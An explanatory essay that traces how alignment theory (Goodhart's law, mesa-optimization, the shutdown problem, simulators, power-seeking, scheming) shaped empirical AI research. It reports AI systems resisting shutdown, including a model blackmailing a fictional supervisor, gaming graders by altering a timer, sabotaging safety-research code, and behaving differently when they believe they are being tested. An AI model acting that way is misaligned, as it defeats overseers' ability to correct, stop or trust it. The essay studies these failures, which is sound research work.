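MIRI's grades and retrospectives show how its researchers judged their own work, but not whether anyone else could use it. People who train and test models have used the vocabulary of at least four concepts from alignment theory: the kinds of Goodhart's law, mesa-optimization, the shutdown problem, and the idea that a language model is a simulator. Of these, only the shutdown problem led to a training method that almost certainly wouldn't exist otherwise.

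### Goodhart's law and reward models

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people rely on them to control something. In the December 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant argued that at least four mechanisms can cause this, and illustrated them with basketball examples.

| Kind | Why the proxy fails | Example | Suggested remedy |
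|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score is partly luck or error | A random seven-foot person is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″ | Find a more closely related proxy |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur under unusual conditions | The tallest person on record needed leg braces to walk | Choose a high score but not an extreme one |
| Causal | Raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller | Check what causes what |
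| Adversarial | Someone else exploits the proxy | Players lie about their height | Keep the proxy secret, if the adversary isn't too clever |

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, added simple mathematical models. In the regressional case, the proxy *M* is the true value *G* plus random error *Z*. If the two are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, the true value to expect from a proxy score of *m* is

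$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When *G* and *Z* have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a proxy score of 4 predicts a true value of only 2. But a score of 6 predicts 3, so picking the highest available score still makes sense. Garrabrant called this kind of failure the most benign for that reason.

Extremal failures can be worse. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who learned on ordinary days how the gauge's readings relate to damage will underestimate the damage in a storm.

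This difference helped Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) interpret an OpenAI experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Since human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models. Then they optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and checked how the gold model scored them.

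The simplest method is best-of-*n*: the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks one. As *n* grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, closely following

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model normally writes, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a *d* of about 2.4, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. According to the formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and loses all its gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to raise the score, gave a similar curve with log *d* in place of the second *d*.

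Simple regressional error can't explain the fall, because under it a higher proxy score always predicts a higher true value. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have a different distribution or that another kind of Goodhart's law was involved, and they suspected extremal failure. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The distinction matters when developers collect fresh comparisons during training to update the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, doing this in *k* rounds reduces extremal failure, which adds β*d* log *k* to the final score, but doesn't reduce regressional error.

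OpenAI would almost certainly have measured over-optimization without Garrabrant's taxonomy, because developers had often seen the effect and needed to know how far they could optimize against a reward model. Gao and colleagues used the taxonomy's four categories only when discussing their results, and ran no experiment to separate them. They expected causal failures to look like regressional ones in their data, and thought their models were too weak for adversarial ones. The only useful distinction left was between regressional and extremal failure, which Demski and Garrabrant relate to the much older distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was about.

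Some later theory is about how often the proxy is *extremely* wrong. Thomas Kwa, who had spent the year on Soares's team at MIRI, worked on this with two colleagues. The usual safeguard against over-optimization is a penalty for moving far from the original model, measured by the "KL divergence" (the *d*² in the formula above). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls only slowly as errors get larger.

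Suppose one answer in a million is of average quality but is mistakenly scored 1,000 points too high. A language model that learns to give such answers 1 percent of the time raises its average score by about 10 points without improving. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08, less than half the divergence produced by picking the better of two answers, so the penalty for the change is tiny. Even random error, supposedly the benign case, can therefore make optimization useless. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works, but they warned that future sources of reward might have heavier-tailed errors.

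*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the tail of the error distribution determines whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or harmful. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a different penalty that, under stated conditions, stops the score from inflating without limit. This work is more useful than the original four categories because developers can measure the tail of a distribution.

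Experimenters have meanwhile extended the measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

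$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the attainable gain by only about 41 percent. If developers increase *K* much beyond log *M*, they risk over-optimizing. Aouad and colleagues cite Manheim and Garrabrant, but their mathematics comes from the problem of choosing among random draws with limited information, and doesn't use the four kinds.

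### Mesa-optimization and goals that generalize wrongly

Training optimizes a network's weights, but the resulting network usually isn't an optimizer itself. An image classifier, for instance, makes few errors but doesn't search for anything. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered the case where training produces a network that does run its own search. They called this a mesa-optimizer and pointed out that its objective could differ from the training objective. Getting the two to match is "inner alignment", and choosing a training objective that reflects what people want is "outer alignment".

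Lauro Langosco and colleagues took up this idea and in 2022 published experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent could still jump and dodge, but it had learned to go right, which during training worked as well as going for the coin. The failure became much less common when the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels.

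Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described a similar case the same year. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and learned to do so by following an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, although it was losing points. Shah and colleagues defined this sort of failure, "goal misgeneralization", by how the system behaves, so it doesn't matter whether the network contains a search. The experimenters had kept the distinction between a system's skills and its goal but dropped mesa-optimization, which is much harder to detect.

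Machine learning researchers already studied models that pick up accidental patterns in their training data. Even without the theory, they would surely have found agents that run past coins, but they might well have recorded this as another failure to generalize. The theory gave them a reason to single out cases where the agent remains competent, which are the dangerous ones if the agent is powerful.

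Models sometimes act differently in situations they identify as tests. Hubinger and colleagues had warned that a system with the wrong goal might do this. In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 had the opportunity to blackmail a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. It did so in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Such differences make tests less informative, but they don't prove that a model has a hidden goal, since it could have learned that different behaviour suits an exercise.

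Alex Turner argued in 2022 that dividing alignment into inner and outer alignment turned one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. The division suggests that developers should first find a reward function that gives high scores only to outcomes people want, even when a very capable optimizer looks for loopholes, and then get the AI system to adopt exactly that function as its goal. Turner thought that nobody knows how to do either step and that neither is necessary. Parents can raise a kind child without a scoring rule that defines kindness, and they don't want the child's only goal to be their approval. On this view, reward is a tool for shaping what a network learns, and the best reward for that purpose needn't describe the desired result.

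This is a good objection to the plan, but it is weaker against using the distinction to diagnose failures. In CoinRun, the reward was correct and the agent still learned the wrong goal, so a developer who looked for a mistake in the reward would have wasted the effort. People who design training methods still separate these two problems. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) list misspecified rewards and misgeneralized goals as separate obstacles, and argue that both should be less serious if the behaviour they want to instil, a lack of concern about being shut down, is simple.

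### From the shutdown problem to a training method

Soares and three colleagues stated the shutdown problem in 2015 as part of MIRI's work on corrigibility. They wanted an agent that lets its programmers correct it or switch it off, doesn't manipulate them, tends to repair its safety measures, and keeps people able to correct it as it changes.

An ordinary utility maximizer won't cooperate with being shut down. Suppose an agent values only coins, and expects to collect 10 if it keeps running and 4 if someone presses its shutdown button now. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. One proposed remedy, "utility indifference", adds a bonus of 6 whenever someone presses the button, so that both outcomes are worth 10. This removes the agent's reason to resist, but the agent also has no reason to keep the button working, and wouldn't spend even one coin to repair it. If the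 bonus is slightly too large, the agent will try to get itself shut down.

In 2024, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had defended incomplete preferences, proved a more general version of the difficulty. An agent that meets six fairly natural conditions will reliably prevent people from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers the other outcome. The proof assumes that the agent prefers one of the two outcomes, and Thornley proposed training agents that have no preference between them.

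Such an agent would prefer one "trajectory", or course of events, to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both. It would prefer 10 coins to 9 if both runs lasted an hour, but it would have no preference between 10 coins in an hour-long run and 4 coins in a minute-long one. As with the egg and the album, this is a gap in its preferences, not indifference. Thornley and colleagues define an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

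A random choice about whether to resist shutdown would be no comfort, so the proposal needs a further step. In the real world, an agent usually can't choose how long it will run, only change the odds. Suppose that it can leave the button alone or spend one coin on making a press very unlikely:

| Option | Coins if it stops early | Coins if it runs on | Chance of running on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 50% |
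| Pay to block the button | 3 | 9 | 99% |

On average, the agent gets 7 coins by leaving the button alone and 8.94 by blocking it, so an expected utility maximizer blocks it. Thornley argues that an agent without preferences between lengths will ignore the last column. It chooses *X* over *Y* whenever

$$\sum_{l} u(X \mid l) > \sum_{l} u(Y \mid l),$$

where *u*(*X* | *l*) is the value it expects from *X* if it runs for length *l*. Leaving the button alone scores 14 and blocking it scores 12, so the agent leaves it alone. The reasoning is that someone who is content to settle a matter by flipping a coin wouldn't pay to bias the coin. This requires extra assumptions about how sensibly the agent behaves, and Thornley and colleagues admit that their argument for them is somewhat speculative.

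To train this behaviour, they put an agent through the same task many times and reduce its reward for lengths it has already chosen often. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m},$$

where *a* is how often the agent has chosen the current length before, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *m* is the most it could have collected in that length of time, and λ is a number such as 0.9. Suppose that there are two lengths, and in four rounds the agent has chosen the long one three times. In round five, its reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long one again, and by about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can.

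Thornley and colleagues tried this on very simple agents in a small grid with three coins and a button that delays shutdown. Agents trained with ordinary rewards learned to press the button almost every time and collect the most valuable coin. Agents trained with the new method pressed it about half the time, and collected the most valuable coin they could reach whether or not they pressed it. They took about as long to train as the others.

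Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and to a language model with 3 billion parameters. On grids they hadn't seen in training, networks trained by the new method collected 74 percent of the coins available in the time they chose, while ordinarily trained networks collected 64 to 67 percent. The first group may have done better because the randomness kept them from memorizing the training grids. The language model answered 1,000 test questions based on written versions of the task. It chose the best long option 436 times and the best short one 564 times, while the ordinarily trained model always chose the long one.

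Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model a chance to resist shutdown by influencing a human overseer. The ordinarily trained model resisted in 91 percent of 100 test cases and the other model in 47 percent. This is an improvement, but in theory the rate should have fallen close to zero, because resisting brought the agent less reward for any given length of time. One would expect about the same rate from a model that had merely learned to choose at random. The proposal's safety depends on the step from having no preference about length to leaving the button alone, and this small test gives that step little support. Cullen and colleagues say that they still have to test it properly.

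Other researchers have turned the shutdown problem into tests of existing models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided being shut down in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 and GPT-5 avoided it in 2 percent of runs or less, but Grok 4 still did so in 72 percent. A team at Google DeepMind then found that the three models it tested stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply. The models may have been trying to finish their task more than to survive.

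Thorstad doubts that the theorems show how hard it would be to shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. When people urgently ask an agent to stop, their request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares even moderately about people would have a reason to comply. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that may not care about people, as a second line of defence if alignment has failed. Thorstad and Thornley therefore disagree partly about how badly alignment might fail, which neither the theorems nor the grids can settle.

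Thorstad also criticizes the new method because it leads agents to collect fewer coins. If an agent could collect 2 coins in a short run and 100 in a long one, the method would train it to choose the short run about half the time. Cullen and colleagues count this as perfectly "useful" because they compare the agent only with others that run for the same time. They acknowledge that the total number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by useful, but an agent that maximized it would prefer longer runs and might therefore resist shutdown. They hope that deployed agents will lose less, because such agents seldom get to choose exactly how long they run, but they haven't tested this.

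Even if the method never works on a powerful system, it is the clearest case of conceptual work producing an algorithm. Economists had studied incomplete preferences since at least the 1960s, but they had no reason to train a machine to have them. Somebody first had to identify completeness as an assumption that an agent could do without. Without that argument, an engineer would probably not have thought to penalize agents for repeating the same length of run. The first experiments came about nine years after the problem was stated.

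### Simulators and personas

The last of the four concepts was a direct response to language models. Theorists had earlier sorted possible AI systems into agents (which pursue a goal without further instructions), genies (which carry out an order and wait for the next), and oracles (which answer questions). In his January 2023 essay *janus simulators*, Scott Alexander wrote that people spent the 2010s arguing over which design was safest. The pseudonymous writer Janus argued in *Simulators*, published in September 2022, that GPT was none of the three and that progress had made "deconfusion" about such systems more pressing.

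A model trained only to predict text doesn't seem to pursue any goal from one prompt to the next. But if the prompt is the beginning of a speech by an ambitious politician, the model will continue it in character. Janus called the model a "simulator" and the characters "simulacra", and compared them to Conway's Game of Life, in which fixed rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid in a definite direction, although the rules themselves have no direction. In the same way, a character can have a goal that the model doesn't have.

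A prompt seldom reveals exactly who is writing. Either a nurse or a smoker could write "I've been thinking about quitting", so a good predictor has to allow for both. *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work* describes this as Janus's other main idea, that a language model generates many possible worlds.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues presented these ideas in an academic paper in 2023. They suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a single character or, more accurately, as holding many possible characters at once, and they credited Janus for the second picture. Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A person playing it starts by thinking of an object, but a language model may not have settled on one even when its reply states that it has. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the model can name a different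 object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies.

The idea became easier to test in 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without mentioning the security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. It didn't do this when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, but it implied different things about the assistant that wrote it. This is the result one would expect if training had changed the model's character and not just its coding.

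OpenAI researchers then looked inside a model trained this way and found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona". The model gave more misaligned answers when they strengthened the pattern and fewer when they weakened it. In other work that year, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found similar patterns for traits such as flattery and used them to predict how a set of training data would change a model. In January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues compared the internal activity of open models as the models played hundreds of roles. One direction in this activity measured how far a model had moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. Conversations that resembled therapy or were about the model's own nature tended to move it further from that role than conversations about programming did.

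Researchers probably didn't need Janus's *Simulators* for any of this. Betley and colleagues found their result by accident, and the methods for finding patterns inside networks were already standard. Jacob Andreas had also independently proposed in 2022 that language models represent the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written a text. *Simulators* did make the idea widely known among alignment researchers, and gave them a ready explanation for the strange results.

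Critics can fairly object that no behaviour could count against the theory, because it explains good behaviour as the model playing a good character and bad behaviour as the model playing a bad one. The internal measurements partly address this objection. They show that a single pattern affects a model's answers on unrelated subjects, and that result could have been different.

A more serious limitation is that *Simulators* was mainly about models trained only to predict text. It appeared just under three months before ChatGPT, and developers now also reward models for completing long tasks. A model can learn to complete them in ways that no human author wrote about, and then it isn't clear whose behaviour it would be simulating. Janus also made the claim conditional on GPT being "inner-aligned", meaning that the network has learned to predict text and isn't pursuing something else. Three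 years earlier, Hubinger and colleagues had raised the question of whether a trained network meets this condition, and studying the characters alone can't answer it.

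## Which clarifications misled, or are still disputed?

Alex Turner proved theorems about when an ideal agent would seek power, then changed his mind about how reward works and declared the theorems practically irrelevant to alignment. People still dispute his essay explaining the new view of reward. They also dispute arguments that count an AI system's possible goals, though in that case optimists about AI are the ones offering to clear up a confusion. The reasoning in all three cases holds under its own assumptions, but people disagree about whether trained networks meet those assumptions.

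### Power-seeking under random goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to do some of the same things, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Nick Bostrom later called this "instrumental convergence". Critics replied that supporters of the idea were attributing human drives to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the debate in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) by proving what an ideal agent would do.

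Turner and his coauthors described the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward. In one of Turner's simplest examples, an agent can eat some candy, after which nothing changes, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. Suppose we draw the rewards independently from one distribution, and the agent is so patient that only the final outcome matters. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent has to wait to reach two of them, so the optimal policy waits in two thirds of cases.

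Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get from there, taken over many reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's patience. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of *n* outcomes has an average reward of *n*/(*n* + 1). An agent that has eaten the candy has one outcome left, so its power is 1/2, while an agent that has waited can still choose between two, so its power is 2/3.

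The general theorem doesn't need independent rewards. Any three different numbers can be assigned to the candy, the chocolate and the hug in six ways, and in four of them the agent has to wait to get the highest. In larger worlds, whenever the best outcome is in the smaller set, the proof swaps that set's rewards with those of a matching part of the larger set, which moves the best outcome into the larger set. So the assignments that favour the smaller set can never outnumber the others. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so for most reward functions in this sense, a patient optimal agent avoids it. It also avoids dying in Pac-Man, because death leads to one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes.

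Even ideal agents don't always seek power. A very impatient agent in the candy example compares the candy only with the waiting, and waits in half of cases. Turner's post introducing the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes a world where a dead end is a better choice than a path with more options under about 91 percent of reward functions, because the agent is impatient and high rewards are common. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers don't choose reward functions at random, and that nobody yet understood when an agent's power-seeking would take power from others.

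A bigger problem is that the theorem is about optimal policies, which developers don't produce. To apply it to a trained network, we have to assume that the network pursues some goal, that it does so almost perfectly, and that it acquired the goal in a way that resembles drawing rewards at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the second assumption by showing that it is enough for a decision-making process to be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its parameters, such as the rewards, can change what it chooses. But the conclusion is still about most settings of the parameters, and training doesn't pick settings evenly.

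In May 2023, Turner added a note to his original post calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". In a discussion of related work, he wrote that he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking and sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers. Adam Shimi had cited Turner's definition of power as an example of successful deconfusion. It may still meet Shimi's standard, which requires a good definition to be firm enough for people to criticize, because the theorem stated its assumptions explicitly and people could easily see where it stopped applying. But Turner thought the work had made its readers worse at reasoning about real systems.

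### An extension to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to repair the link to training. They assumed that an agent learns some goal under which all its actions in training were optimal. Many goals meet this condition, because training doesn't limit how the agent values states it never visited. The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on.

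Suppose that the agent has a goal under which shutting down is best. We can swap the value of shutdown with the value of some other state that the agent can keep returning to. The altered goal fits the training equally well, but now the agent carries on, because it can collect the larger reward again and again. If there are *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least *n* counterparts that don't, so the share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is at least

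$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With nine states, that share is 90 percent. It is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each of the compatible goals. Krakovna and Kramar listed this as an assumption. They also assumed that the agent learns a goal, cares a great deal about the distant future, and cannot get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They asked for research on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

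Turner answered that trained networks already contradicted them. He had studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network tended to go to that corner, and searched for cheese more strongly once it was there. Very few of the goals compatible with its training would lead to this behaviour. For example, a compatible goal could just as well value the bottom left-hand square in every new maze. Turner had predicted the network's behaviour informally, by asking which features of the mazes had coincided with reward.

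Krakovna granted that the set of compatible goals doesn't predict how a network will generalize. She thought it could still predict power-seeking, since power would help with most of the motives a network might pick up, including the ones Turner described. Turner accepted that the prediction followed from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions were probable. He had also defended his informal account, writing that it was "better to be informal and right than to be formal and wrong". Krakovna replied that it is hard to tell whether an informal claim is right, and objected that he used words like "motivations" without defining them. The maze result counts against assuming that goals are drawn at random, but it doesn't test whether a capable agent with ordinary, non-random motives would resist being shut down.

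A later philosophical paper, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), also finds some truth in instrumental convergence but questions how much it predicts. To predict what an agent will do, we have to rank its options by how much power they give it, and often we can't. If one job offers more money and another offers more influential friends, which is more useful depends on the agent's goals. The paper argues that predictions are more likely to succeed when an agent has the chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. People who fear an AI takeover care most about those cases, and nobody can safely test them by experiment.

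### What reward does to a network

Turner explained his change of mind in July 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*, which LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page lists as an example of the genre. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for the results. In a common family of methods called policy gradients, the training procedure then changes the network's weights θ in proportion to

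$$R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action *a* in situation *s*. The second factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely, and the reward *R* determines how far to move them. A reward of 3 reinforces an action three times as strongly as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves the weights where they were. (In practice, developers usually subtract the reward they expected, so that a disappointing result makes the action less likely.)

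The formula doesn't require the network to represent *R* or have it as a goal. The reward is a multiplier in the update, and the network may never receive it as an input. Turner suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which doesn't suggest something desirable.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as noticing rubbish and grabbing it. Turner argued that if the robot later became clever enough to understand the button, it would have no reason to press the button itself, because doing so would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. He thought the same would hold for most goals "by instrumental convergence", so he was still relying on the idea behind his theorems, though not on the theorems themselves.

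Turner was correcting a real mistake. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had called reinforcement learning unpromising, arguing that it typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. Developers later used it, with human feedback, to make language models follow instructions. Some defended Bostrom's view by saying that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answered that it selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If a network is rewarded for reaching a target, and the target is the only red object in the room, a network that seeks red objects scores just as well as one that seeks reward.

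Reviewers have mostly accepted this much. One wrote that they had been able to recite the vocabulary of mesa-optimization for months, but that the mismatch between a system's goals and its training objective made sense to them only after they read the essay. The same reviewer had some sympathy with people who thought Turner went too far, since there might be good arguments for expecting reward-seeking even if it isn't true by definition. An experienced alignment researcher agreed with the lesson but found it stated "far too strongly", and thought Turner overestimated how many people made the mistake. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, by the pseudonymous Max H, calls the claims true and important and then rephrases them more narrowly.

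A more serious objection is about scope. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in October 2024, cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, is rewarded for winning and searches for moves that lead to positions it expects to win from. One critic complained that Turner treated systems that plan as annoying exceptions, when they are the ones people should worry about. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods in which the system doesn't learn a separate model of the world. Developers often train language models with such methods, so the essay still applies to them. But language models can also plan by writing out their reasoning, which makes the critic's complaint harder to dismiss.

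### Models that game their grading

Since 2025, many people have thought that language models refute the essay. In June 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of research engineering tasks. For example, when asked to make a program run faster, it sometimes altered the timer to make the program appear fast. People call this "reward hacking", and it looks like the behaviour of something that wants reward.

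Turner replied in December 2025 that the term covers two different things. *Specification gaming* means finding an unintended way to pass, such as writing the expected answers to the tests into a program that should calculate them. *Reward optimization* means raising the reward for its own sake, even at the expense of the task. His essay had denied only that training would produce systems that mainly optimize reward. Turner himself had forgotten this for a while and drafted a post conceding that his predictions were partly wrong. He blamed the word "reward", whose associations he had tried to remove in 2022.

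The direct evidence on reward optimization is limited. Researchers at Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. That supports Turner, but the model is now old and the experiment tested only one way to pursue reward. The altered timer in METR's tests is harder to classify, because the model changed the measurement instead of finding an odd solution to the task. Even so, the change doesn't show the model's motive. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" may care about reward, may want it for some other purpose, or may be using the word loosely. Turner proposed a stricter test: when a system must choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward, it should choose the reward more than 70 percent of the time, in varied settings, without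 anyone having told or shown it how. He predicted that ordinary training would not produce such a system.

Other experiments support the more general idea that training strengthens whatever led to an answer. In August 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner had a language model write solutions under instructions that encouraged cheating, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without the instructions. The model then cheated more often, apparently because its written reasoning had dwelt on cheating even when its answers were honest. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage code for safety research. It did this much less if researchers told it during training that cheating was allowed. The reward was the same with or without this permission, so the reward alone can't explain what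 the model learned.

Turner has given up one of his 2022 arguments, that a system would learn to care about the things its task involved, such as rubbish, long before it could understand reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may have thoughts about earning it from the start, which training can reinforce. For this and other reasons, he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then. Other researchers study it as a real possibility, and a March 2026 post proposed toy scaling laws for when reward-seeking emerges.

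In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris pointed out that several kinds of motivation would do equally well in training. A model could be motivated by reward, or by gaining power later and behave well to get it, or it could have a mix of habits that happen to score highly. Its behaviour in training would look the same in each case, so researchers need some other reason to expect one motivation over another.

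### Counting the schemers

Some people have tried to supply that reason by counting. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined "scheming", in which an AI system behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. One of the arguments runs as follows:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them.
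3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

A later post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. The power-seeking theorems take this form when people use them to make predictions, which is why Turner called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments".

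Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. Consider a network learning to add two numbers, each from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. If the network sees 992 problems in training, the number of ways to get all of those right and answer the others somehow is

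$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992}.$$

If we picked one of these functions at random, it would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 tries. But networks trained this way do learn to solve new problems, because training strongly favours some functions over others. Counting the functions leaves this out, so it wrongly leads us to expect the network to memorize its 992 answers and learn nothing about addition.

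Belrose and Pope traced the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if we know no reason to prefer one. The rule gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If every volume is equally likely, only an eighth do, because a 50-centimetre cube has an eighth of the largest cube's volume. Counting goals raises the same problem, since no way of listing them is more justified than the others.

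MIRI used deconfusion to argue that people were too confused to build advanced AI safely, while here two optimists used it to argue that a prominent reason for fear rested on confusion, so the method favours neither side. Carlsmith welcomed the challenge, saying that arguments about scheming had received far too little scrutiny. Another commenter thought the strict version of the argument, in which every goal is equally likely, was very weak. A "hazy" version holds only that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training avoids them all. The commenter thought this version was stronger but still weak.

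One defender objected to the comparison with addition, arguing that networks generalize well today partly because researchers spent years finding techniques that prevent memorization. Someone who had worried about memorization beforehand would therefore have been right. Nobody has yet found techniques that prevent scheming, and developers may not get many attempts.

Evan Hubinger, who had written about deceptive AI systems for years, agreed that a counting argument can't count functions, but said his own arguments counted settings of the weights, or programs weighted by their simplicity. Counting settings can give a very different answer, because many settings produce the same function. Suppose a million settings produce one function that generalizes, while 1,000 functions that only memorize have ten settings each. The memorizing functions outnumber the generalizing one by 1,000 to one, but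 a randomly chosen setting generalizes about 99 percent of the time. Turner cited some evidence that this kind of count predicts well what training finds. He also thought nobody understands the weights of large networks well enough to do the count for scheming, and Hubinger agreed.

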